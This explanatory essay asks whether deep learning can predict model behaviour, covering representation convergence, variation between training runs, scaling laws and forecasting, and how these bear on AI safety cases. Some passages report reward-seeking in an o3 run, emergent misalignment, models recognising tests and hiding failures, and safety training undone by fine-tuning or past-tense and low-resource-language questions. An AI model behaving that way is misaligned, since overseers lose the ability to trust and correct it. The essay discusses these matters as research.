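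"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and gives three reasons why scale should increase this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution. Networks are also biased towards simple functions, and this bias, which should be stronger in larger networks, narrows the choice further. However, models can't fully converge if their inputs carry different information. For instance, it is hard to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" in a picture.

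The highest agreement between text and vision models was only 0.16. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01, so the models clearly share something. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Two networks can give every input the same nearest neighbour but place the inputs at very different distances from each other. This happens if one network places three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. A measure called linear CKA takes the distances into account. It works roughly like a correlation between two tables, one for each network, that list how similar every pair of inputs is in that network.

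*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that measures like CKA tend to give larger models higher similarity scores even when the representations are unrelated. CKA takes each model's table of how similar its representations of different inputs are, and compares the tables. When a representation has far more dimensions than there are inputs, each input can look similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to everything else, so the tables of two unrelated models can look alike. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a larger model has more chances of a high score by luck.

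To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the best score many times, and found the threshold that shuffled data exceeded only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.17, so the larger model no longer looks better aligned.

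After the correction, the correlation between linear CKA and how good the language model was fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which inputs are close to each other, but not on a common overall geometry.

This may go too far. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend, because the layers that score highest by chance tend to set the threshold. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the trend kept its sign. They regard whether models converge in overall geometry as an open question.

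The agreement on neighbours also has limits. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of text and vision models with many more pictures to choose neighbours from. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Both models may match a car with another car when a small collection has nothing closer, but with millions of pictures the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to using ten neighbours throughout, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of pictures, the score stayed about the same. Text and vision models therefore seem to share broad categories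 but not finer distinctions.

Models that take the same kind of input agree much more closely. In the same enlarged collections, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Six language models from different families, given long captions of photographs, also ranked the similarities within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence of convergence among language models, although they probably learned from much of the same internet text.

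Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continues in newer models, using 55 language models, some stronger than any in the original study. Agreement with vision models levelled off when they ranked the language models by tests of knowledge and reasoning, but continued to rise somewhat when they ranked them by how well they predict text.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that a rise in one similarity score doesn't imply convergence in every respect. Two networks can behave identically and still have different representations. Suppose a network places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), so the first input is closest to the second. If another network doubles the first coordinate and halves the weights that read it, its outputs are the same, but the second input is now at (2, 0) and the first is closest to the third. Shi and colleagues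 proved that in a simple linear network trained without weight decay, this kind of freedom can keep separate runs from agreeing on distances, however much data they have. Weight decay removes the freedom, so convergence can depend on the training method as well as on scale. However, several of their predictions failed on networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Circuits whose parts change

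Researchers can also compare models by their mechanisms. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the Pythia language models across 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to", where the correct answer is "Anna". At the end of training, a Pythia model with 160 million weights did this in three steps. Some attention heads detected the repeated name, others used this to steer attention away from it, and a last group copied the remaining name or suppressed the repeated one.

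The heads that carried out these steps changed during training. One head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and as heads lost a function, others took it over. Tigges and colleagues therefore measured how much each step depended on heads of the expected type, whichever heads those were. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. It stayed stable through training and was also high in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The models differed slightly; for example, the larger ones used a type of head that the smallest did not.

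Models of different sizes come from separate training runs, so this is some evidence that runs converge on the same method. But the models shared their design and training data, and the researchers didn't repeat a run with another random seed. They also chose tasks that small models can do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

### A hundred runs of BERT

The best-known evidence against convergence comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019). They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run began with the same pretrained weights, and the runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

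They then tested the runs on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the pairs below, the first sentence does not imply the second, so a model that always used the shortcut would score 0% and guessing would score 50%:

| Test | Example | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
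| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Added phrase | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On the ordinary test, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, so those results gave no sign of how much the runs would differ on the swapped sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training data leave many equally good solutions and that each run reaches one of them by chance. All 100 runs failed on passives, however, so a general claim about that failure would be safe for this model and training set.

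Later work found that training runs fall into groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and co-authors in which the models that relied on word overlap and those that made more use of syntax lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, meaning that the loss rises on the way from one group to the other. Biderman and colleagues cite further studies, one from 2025, in which runs near the threshold of a new ability fell into clusters, each with its own behaviour and internal mechanism.

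Averages can be misleading near a threshold. Suppose half the runs have learned a rule and score 95%, while the other half haven't and score 5%. The average is 50%, but no run scores close to that. Five runs would all land in the same group about 6% of the time, and a researcher who saw only those five would conclude the behaviour was stable.

### When the data leave the choice open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same problem in a wide range of systems, including medical ones designed for real use. They distinguish two reasons why a model might fail outside its training data. Sometimes the wrong rule does better on the training data. For example, doctors may have drawn ink marks around suspicious patches of skin, which a classifier can use. Every run should then learn the same flaw.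 In other cases the task is underspecified, and separate runs can learn different rules. Repeating the training can therefore help researchers find out which problem they have.

Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is how many days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But if nothing else changes, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and about 5% in the second. The starting values in the fitting procedure can determine which forecast it produces.

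Researchers trained ten networks to detect eye disease, varying only the random starting weights at fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. In a similar set of networks for skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type seemed to vary more between runs than chance would explain, though the researchers call that result exploratory.

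They also repeated BERT's pretraining five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. The models did about equally well on a test of whether two sentences have similar meanings. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds contributed to the differences.

For ordinary photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from scratch. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. The spread in this table is the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points:

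| Test | ResNet-50, average | Spread | BiT, average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

BiT, the larger network, was much more accurate on every test, but its runs still varied more on the difficult pictures than on ordinary ones. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 25% of the objects in unusual settings, compared with 51% for two copies of ResNet-50. Scale may have caused some of that difference, but all the copies of BiT started from the same pretrained weights, which would also make them more alike.

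### How many runs a general claim needs

The number of runs depends on how rare an exception the researcher wants to catch. If a share *p* of all runs behave differently from the rest, the chance of missing every one of them in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one:

| Share of runs that behave differently | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
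| 1% | 299 |

Scimeca and colleagues used ten runs in their test of colour and shape. If all ten runs prefer colour, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of all runs would not. That is enough to say that these networks usually prefer colour, but not that they always do.

Estimating an average can take even more runs. BERT's scores on the swapped sentences had a standard deviation of 17 points, so a researcher would need about 45 runs to know the average to within 5 points. One run would be enough on the ordinary test. As a rough rule, five runs can show whether a behaviour varies a lot, and about 30 can support a claim that nearly all runs share it. When the runs differ, it's better to report the whole range than the average.

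The claim also has to describe something that stays the same between runs. "Pythia models copy the name that appears only once" is more likely to hold across runs than a claim about a particular attention head. Claims about features found by sparse autoencoders are also risky, because the features can change with the autoencoder's own seed. But a description can also be too general. The 100 copies of BERT all learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, but knowing that wouldn't help predict what a given copy does with a swapped sentence.

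This rule is hard to follow for frontier models, because a full training run costs so much that a company normally does only one. One run is enough to support claims about that particular model, which may be all its users need, but not to show that the same recipe would produce the same behaviour again. For example, Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during one run of o3, but testing more checkpoints from that run wouldn't show whether it would also increase in a second run.

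A company could save money by repeating only the fine-tuning instead of the whole training run. This was enough to reveal large differences in BERT, but it would miss any variation that comes from pretraining. Researchers can also train many small models, if the behaviour already appears at that size, or compare models from different companies. If models from different companies agree despite their different designs, the behaviour probably doesn't depend on the seed, though it may depend on text that they all learned from. If they disagree, researchers can't attribute the disagreement to the seed, because the models differ in too many other ways.

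### Testing whether scale removes the variation

Huh, Koepke and their colleagues mostly compared different models rather than repeated runs of the same one, so their results can't settle whether separate runs produce the same kind of model. A direct test would be to train about 30 language models from scratch at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed within each size, and give them sentences on which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

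The spread would probably shrink with size on any fixed test, because models that get nearly everything right have little room to differ. The researchers would need harder questions for the larger models, to keep the average near 50% at every size. With 1,000 questions, the scores of runs that had the same chance of getting each question right would still have a standard deviation of up to about 1.6 points. If the spread fell from 17 points to about that level as the models grew, and the runs also made their mistakes on the same questions, scale would have removed the variation. If the larger models agreed on the easy sentences but split into clusters on harder ones, the variation would only have moved to whatever the models had just begun to learn.

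## Can a general science predict the next model, and is one needed?

A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it can't repeat the run 30 times to see how such models tend to behave. It has to work that out from smaller or earlier ones. Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of whether researchers have a science that can do this, each harder than the one before:

- Can they predict a property of a model from its training set-up, before the run ends and ideally before it begins?
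- Can they intervene when a run is heading somewhere undesirable, and redirect it?
- Can they design a training procedure that reliably produces a property they chose in advance?

Biderman and colleagues treat these abilities as signs of understanding, not the goal. Someone could pass the first test by fitting a curve to past runs, or the third by trying recipes until one succeeded, without knowing why the curve or the recipe worked.

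### Scaling laws

The best forecasts so far are of loss. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's final loss to its number of weights, the amount of training data and the computing power ("compute") used in training. Kaplan and co-authors found in 2020 that the loss of language models falls as a power of each. The teaching site KubeDojo gives the exponents as about 0.076 for weights, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

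Later formulas usually add a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would have some loss. A common form is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other numbers to past runs (*E* is the floor). Compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so on a fixed budget a larger model sees less text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the result of splitting the budget in the best way: the excess over the floor shrinks as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). If α and β are both 0.3, that exponent is −0.15, and the best plan is to increase the weights and the data at the same rate.

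Suppose the floor is 1.7 and the smallest run has an excess of 2:

| Compute | Excess over the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.70 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 3.12 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 2.20 |

A developer could train the first three models and forecast the loss of the fourth. But one who left out the floor and fitted a plain power law through the first and third losses, 3.70 and 2.70, would forecast 1.97 for the largest run. The mistake would be hard to notice from the second run, where the plain law gives 3.16 and the true loss is 3.12, a difference of 1.5%. Changing the random seed alone can alter the loss by up to 4%, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024).

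Careful forecasters have nevertheless done very well. Marin, a team that trains open language models, registered a forecast of the final loss before the largest run in its Delphi series, which trained a model with 25 billion weights on 600 billion tokens of text. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 300 times less compute than the run. The team then registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights, of which only 16 billion are active at a time. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the final loss was lower than forecast, which still counts as a forecasting error.

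The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-physics data, then used it to predict the loss of five models trained later. The largest error was 0.66%.

Companies rely on such forecasts when they plan runs. Lockwood notes that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments with 0.1% of its compute, and that companies now use scaling laws to help decide the size of supercomputers costing billions of dollars. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2023), forecasts also make it easier to get funding for a run that costs many millions.

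Predictions from very small runs have a worse record. *Small-Scale Experiments* says the promise of predictable performance "proved difficult to keep". It cites work that traced a disagreement between the two leading scaling studies to their small-scale experiments, and a survey that found many published estimates hard to reproduce.

### Fitting the curve and explaining it

Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Proposed explanations are based on the data, the architecture or the optimiser. No theory can yet reliably predict a realistic model's exponent from a description of its data and design.

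In one proposed explanation, described by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, the strengths of the patterns in the data fall off as a power law, and the loss follows a power law as a result. As a simple example, suppose the *k*th strongest pattern contributes 1/*k*² to the error until the model learns it, and a model with *N* units of capacity learns the *N* strongest. The remaining error is then about 1/*N*, so ten times the capacity removes about nine-tenths of the error. If the contributions fell off more slowly, as 1/*k*^1.1, ten times the capacity would remove only about a fifth.

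A researcher could test this kind of account in a way that isn't possible with a fitted curve, by measuring the patterns in a new dataset, calculating the exponent from them and registering it before training any models. Scaling laws are currently more like Kepler's ellipses than Newton's law of gravity, because they describe a trend accurately but give little guidance about what would happen if someone changed the system.

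The usual formula also fails in cases that a correct theory should handle. Its predicted loss goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero, but a model that has learned nothing can still assign equal probability to every option and get a finite loss. The formula also implies that adding weights always helps, even with so little data that a real network would overfit. A model of the training process might do better, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) takes a step in this direction by predicting loss from the model's size, the batch size and the number of updates. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a standard scaling law, which can't handle changes in batch size.

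### Transferring learning rates

Theory has contributed more to the choice of learning rate. With the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers would have to search for it again at every size. Searching on the largest model would be extremely expensive.

This is because a unit in a wide layer adds up more inputs. Suppose one training step changes each incoming weight by the learning rate η, in the direction that raises the unit's output. If every input is 1, the step changes the output of a unit with 256 inputs by 256η, and that of a unit with 4,096 inputs by 4,096η. A rate that suits the narrow network therefore changes the output in the wide one 16 times too much. Dividing the rate by 16 makes the change the same as in the narrow network.

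A set of rules called the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, makes such corrections throughout the network. Theorists derived it by asking how each setting must change as the width goes to infinity to keep training from blowing up or stalling. They found that only lazy and rich training were possible in that limit, and μP produces the rich kind. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best learning rate stayed almost constant across transformers of different widths under μP. A developer can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one.

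Here the explanation came with the prediction, but it is incomplete. The theory describes what happens as width goes to infinity, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully account for how well the method works at the widths people use. It also concerns a training setting, the learning rate, and a developer can't use that to tell whether the finished model will prefer colour to shape.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

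People who use a model care about what it can do, which its loss indicates only indirectly. Models with the same loss tend to get similar scores on other tasks, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds little agreement on how to forecast those scores. In the best cases, plotting the score against some transformation of the loss gives nearly a straight line, but in other cases it doesn't.

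A simple calculation shows one source of the trouble. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model's reliability at each step may improve smoothly, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs fast. A forecaster who has only small models sees only scores near zero. Letting each model try many times can reveal differences between weak models. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts.

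*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of such success rates on the Pythia models. It used models trained with less compute to predict the performance of the largest one, which has 12 billion weights. The forecasts were useful when some of these models used at least a hundredth of the largest model's compute. When all of them used less than that, the errors grew and the fitted numbers became unreliable.

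Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks could be predicted directly from training compute. Marin also forecasts scores on tests of knowledge, coding and school maths. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the best score developers can reach with a given amount of compute, and found that this score was mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning.

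The most accurate forecasting method may explain the least. Performance on some tasks stops improving as models grow, and on others it gets worse, so no single formula fits them all. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore trained a neural network to make the forecasts from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula, and it worked on families of models that weren't in its training data. It passes the first test for many benchmarks, but anyone who wanted to know why performance on a task gets worse with scale would have to explain the forecasting network as well as the original model.

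### Which texts a model will memorise

Language models can recite some of their training text, which is a problem if that text includes private information. A developer could forecast that a model will memorise 1% of its training text without knowing whether somebody's home address is in that 1%. Researchers working with Pythia therefore tried to predict which particular sequences a large model would memorise, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the same model. The early checkpoints gave better predictions, but the researchers concluded that neither method was good enough. Others have since repeated the work, and Biderman and colleagues still list the question as open.

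A broader prediction was more successful. Before testing, the Pythia team guessed that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods found one.

Memorisation depends on more than lateness, which may be why individual sequences are so hard to predict. Models usually memorise a text word for word only after repeated exposure, and many apparent exceptions follow a template the model could fill in anyway. One study found that models absorb new text most readily 10–20% of the way through training, although they have more spare capacity before that. Perhaps they first need to learn enough language to store a passage efficiently. No theory yet combines these factors into a forecast.

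### Intervention and design

Developers already intervene in training runs when the loss departs from its forecast, but there are few examples of intervention for other properties. Biderman and colleagues describe one by Chen and co-authors, who noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly, shortly before their grammar improves. When the researchers changed when this representation formed, the timing of the improvement in grammar changed too. A developer might similarly stop a harmful bias from forming by changing the mix of data partway through training, but this is still mostly a proposal.

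Design is further off, even for simple targets. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to draw women in each profession in proportion to their real share of it. Matching the share of women in the training pictures to that target isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that works. When OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company changed the pictures without changing the model, by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts.

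The best partial success in design may be OpenAI's training on beneficial behaviour, where a small share of special conversations improved a model's scores on most of 53 other tests. The developers got a change in the direction they chose, but they had no theory for predicting its size or the few tests on which the model would do worse.

### Results that nobody had forecast

Several of the most important facts about generalisation surprised researchers. Classical theory suggested that larger networks would generalise worse and that gradient descent would get stuck in poor solutions. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that deep learning contradicted both expectations. Research on double descent and related work has explained part of this, but only after the results were known.

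Researchers also explained emergent misalignment after they found it, and the team that trained a model on old bird names offered no general way to tell which other datasets would have such effects. A less alarming surprise was that early in training, OpenFold, a model that predicts protein shapes, produced nearly flat versions of the final shapes, as if it were learning one spatial dimension at a time. This looks like a simplicity bias, but Biderman and colleagues can't say which known simplicity bias researchers could have used to predict it.

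Experts also seem to have underestimated how fast models would improve. In November 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, probably mainly because AI was helping with the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. However, METR's estimate ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, so its low end matches the top of Greenblatt's forecast. METR's figure also includes the effect of causes other than AI.

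### Engineering without theory

The history of AI is a good argument against waiting for theory. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, compares three approaches. Early symbolic programs followed explicit rules, so their makers could trace every step, but the programs failed outside narrow settings. Classical statistical learning had theorems about generalisation, but making its models larger didn't reliably improve them. Deep learning had the weakest theory of the three but was far more successful than the others.

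Nguyen attributes this partly to benchmarks, which measure a model and also give developers a target to optimise, so they can improve a system without understanding it. On this view, testing does the job in AI that theory does in physics. Few other fields have tests like this. Aircraft designers can't optimise a design automatically, and doctors can't ethically try millions of treatments.

Biderman and colleagues accept that engineering has worked, but they object that its successes are local. A fix for one model may fail on the next, and nobody can anticipate the failure. Their main comparison is with aviation, where early designers tinkered with wing shapes and flight became a predictable engineering discipline only after modern aerodynamics was developed. But the same history also supports the engineers, because the Wright brothers used careful wind-tunnel measurements to fly well before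 the theory was complete. Much of what AI needs soon may be similar tools for careful measurement.

Simon and colleagues reply that theory is useful before it is finished, and the transfer of learning rates supports their claim. That is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that engineers would have been unable to make progress without it.

Nguyen thinks the argument for engineering fails for alignment, the task of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. A benchmark can show that a model is able to do something, but it is much harder to show by sampling that a model will never do something, particularly in untested conditions. If a model caused a disaster in one in every million conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would miss it 99% of the time. Anyone relying on tests would need a reason to think that the untested cases resemble the tested ones, and that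 reason would be a theory of generalisation, however crude.

### Are networks too complex for a science?

Some sceptics think no amount of effort will produce a useful theory. Nguyen describes a difficulty that older sciences mostly avoid. A chemist knows whether a question is about atoms or cells, but a strange answer from a language model might be due to single neurons, the interaction of layers, the optimiser or the data. There may also be no short description of what a network computes.

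Complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem takes to solve, makes part of this worry precise. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest set of units that can reproduce some behaviour of a network. A network with only 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clever method wouldn't need to check them all, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in 2024 that basic questions about finding circuits are infeasible to answer in general, even approximately. Faster computers don't help much here, because each extra unit can multiply the work.

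These results concern the hardest cases, and trained networks may be much easier. Researchers have found the mechanism that small networks use for modular addition, for example. Training also looks hopeless in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually works. The proofs are a more serious obstacle to guaranteeing that a large model contains no dangerous mechanism, because a guarantee can't depend on hoping that the model is an easy case.

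They are also irrelevant to forecasts that don't require finding a circuit. Simon and colleagues compare the study of training settings to the study of fluids. Nobody can calculate the exact path of turbulent water in a pipe, but an engineer can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from the Reynolds number, which combines the water's speed, density and viscosity with the width of the pipe. Biderman and colleagues make a similar argument from thermodynamics and genetics, where averages can be predicted even though individual events can't. Scaling laws show that at least one average in deep learning is predictable, but it is still unknown whether honesty or a preference for shortcuts is too.

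### Safety work that cannot wait

Even if a general science is possible, it may arrive too late. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine calls that timing an outlier and says most of the AI safety community expects such extreme risks to be a few years away. Even a few years is a short time for science. Simon and colleagues hope to answer their open questions within a decade, and companies will have released many models by then. People deciding this month whether a model is safe enough need filters, monitors and further training that already work.

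Biderman and colleagues agree that such measures are often necessary, and want a science of training to supplement them. They add that the current measures are brittle. Researchers have undone safety training by fine-tuning a model on harmless data, and by asking a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training text.

A review from October 2026 shows how the lack of a general science affects a real decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training these models received, and the results of alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

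Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

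Anthropic's first ground is a forecast about the next model based on previous ones, which is the first of the three tests. A company forecasting loss can state the curve, the expected error and the range over which the curve has held, but for misalignment it has only a few earlier models and no known curve. Having four grounds also helps less than it seems to. If each independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The chance would be much higher if one hidden problem, such as models recognising when they are being tested, could make several of them wrong at once.

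The review therefore supports both sides. The company couldn't wait for a science and had to use the available evidence. But the conclusion that a model is safe mainly because its capability is limited gets weaker as models become more capable, and better filters alone wouldn't make up for that.

### Leaving the science to AI

If AI systems take over AI research, human theorists may have little to add. The AI systems may already be good at forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave language models the early part of a training run and its settings, and asked for the rest of the loss curve. In one example, Claude Opus 5 saw the first 20% of a run by a very small model. Its average error was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for assuming that the loss would stay at its last observed value. Without the settings, its error rose to 0.58, so it was using its knowledge of training well. Forecasts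 like these could be accurate, need little compute and be available for every run.

The research itself is also speeding up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence because Anthropic redacted some of the most important data. In the company's statement on the findings, quoted by Mother Jones, co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

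Simon and colleagues give three replies: theory is already useful, breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and human oversight of AI requires a theory that humans can follow. The second seemed more plausible in April 2026, when they wrote it, than it does after a year in which AI systems proved famous conjectures. The third doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system makes the discovery. If an AI system found a theory of generalisation and explained it well, people could use the theory to check AI systems, including the one that found it.

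Biderman and colleagues worry about a different outcome, in which automated research produces better models but no explanation. The people in charge would have a black box that improves other black boxes. An accurate forecaster would still be useful to them, as long as they could check its forecasts against what happened. They couldn't do that for a failure a model hides, or for one that would be catastrophic the first time it occurred.

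### Forecasts that would decide the matter

Marin's registered forecasts offer a model for settling much of this. A team would publish its predictions before a run begins, covering behaviour as well as loss, and would also publish the prediction of some simple rival method:

| Property | What the team would register | Rival to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Which of 10,000 chosen passages the model will recite | The passages that a smaller model recites |
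| Shortcuts | How often it will follow the intended rule where a shortcut disagrees | The rate for the previous model |
| Emergent misalignment | How often it will misbehave elsewhere after fine-tuning on each of 20 new datasets | The average for earlier datasets |
| Reward-seeking | How far its behaviour will follow its beliefs about the grader | A line through earlier checkpoints |

Each forecast should be a range. If a team gives 80% ranges for 20 quantities, about 16 of the results should fall inside their ranges. Very wide ranges would pass this check without being useful, so the forecasts should also be closer to the results than the rival's are. A language model's forecasts would be a good second rival.

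To tell an explanation from a fitted curve, the team would have to test a condition with no past runs, such as a new type of data. A theory based on the patterns in the data gives a basis for predicting the exponent there, which a curve fitted to web text does not. The test run should also be at least 100 times larger than the runs used to make the forecast, because the Pythia forecasts stopped working at roughly that multiple and a sudden change there would do the most harm.

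To test intervention, the team needs a comparison. It could copy the checkpoint 20% of the way through a run, change the data in one copy, and register a prediction that memorisation of private text will fall from, say, 5% to 1% with no rise in loss. To test design, it could register a target, such as a model that draws women in 40% of its pictures of judges, and try to get within three percentage points of it on the first attempt. It could then repeat the test with professions it hadn't practised on.

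If forecasts derived from theory were the most accurate on new data over several runs, Biderman and Simon would have their science. If language models or fitted curves were just as accurate, engineers could reasonably rely on those within the range where they had been checked. If no method were more accurate than assuming that the next model will behave like the last one, the sceptics would be right for now, and a safety case built on earlier models would deserve much less trust. A company that didn't want to reveal its plans could give its forecasts before training to an outside evaluator, who would publish them afterwards.
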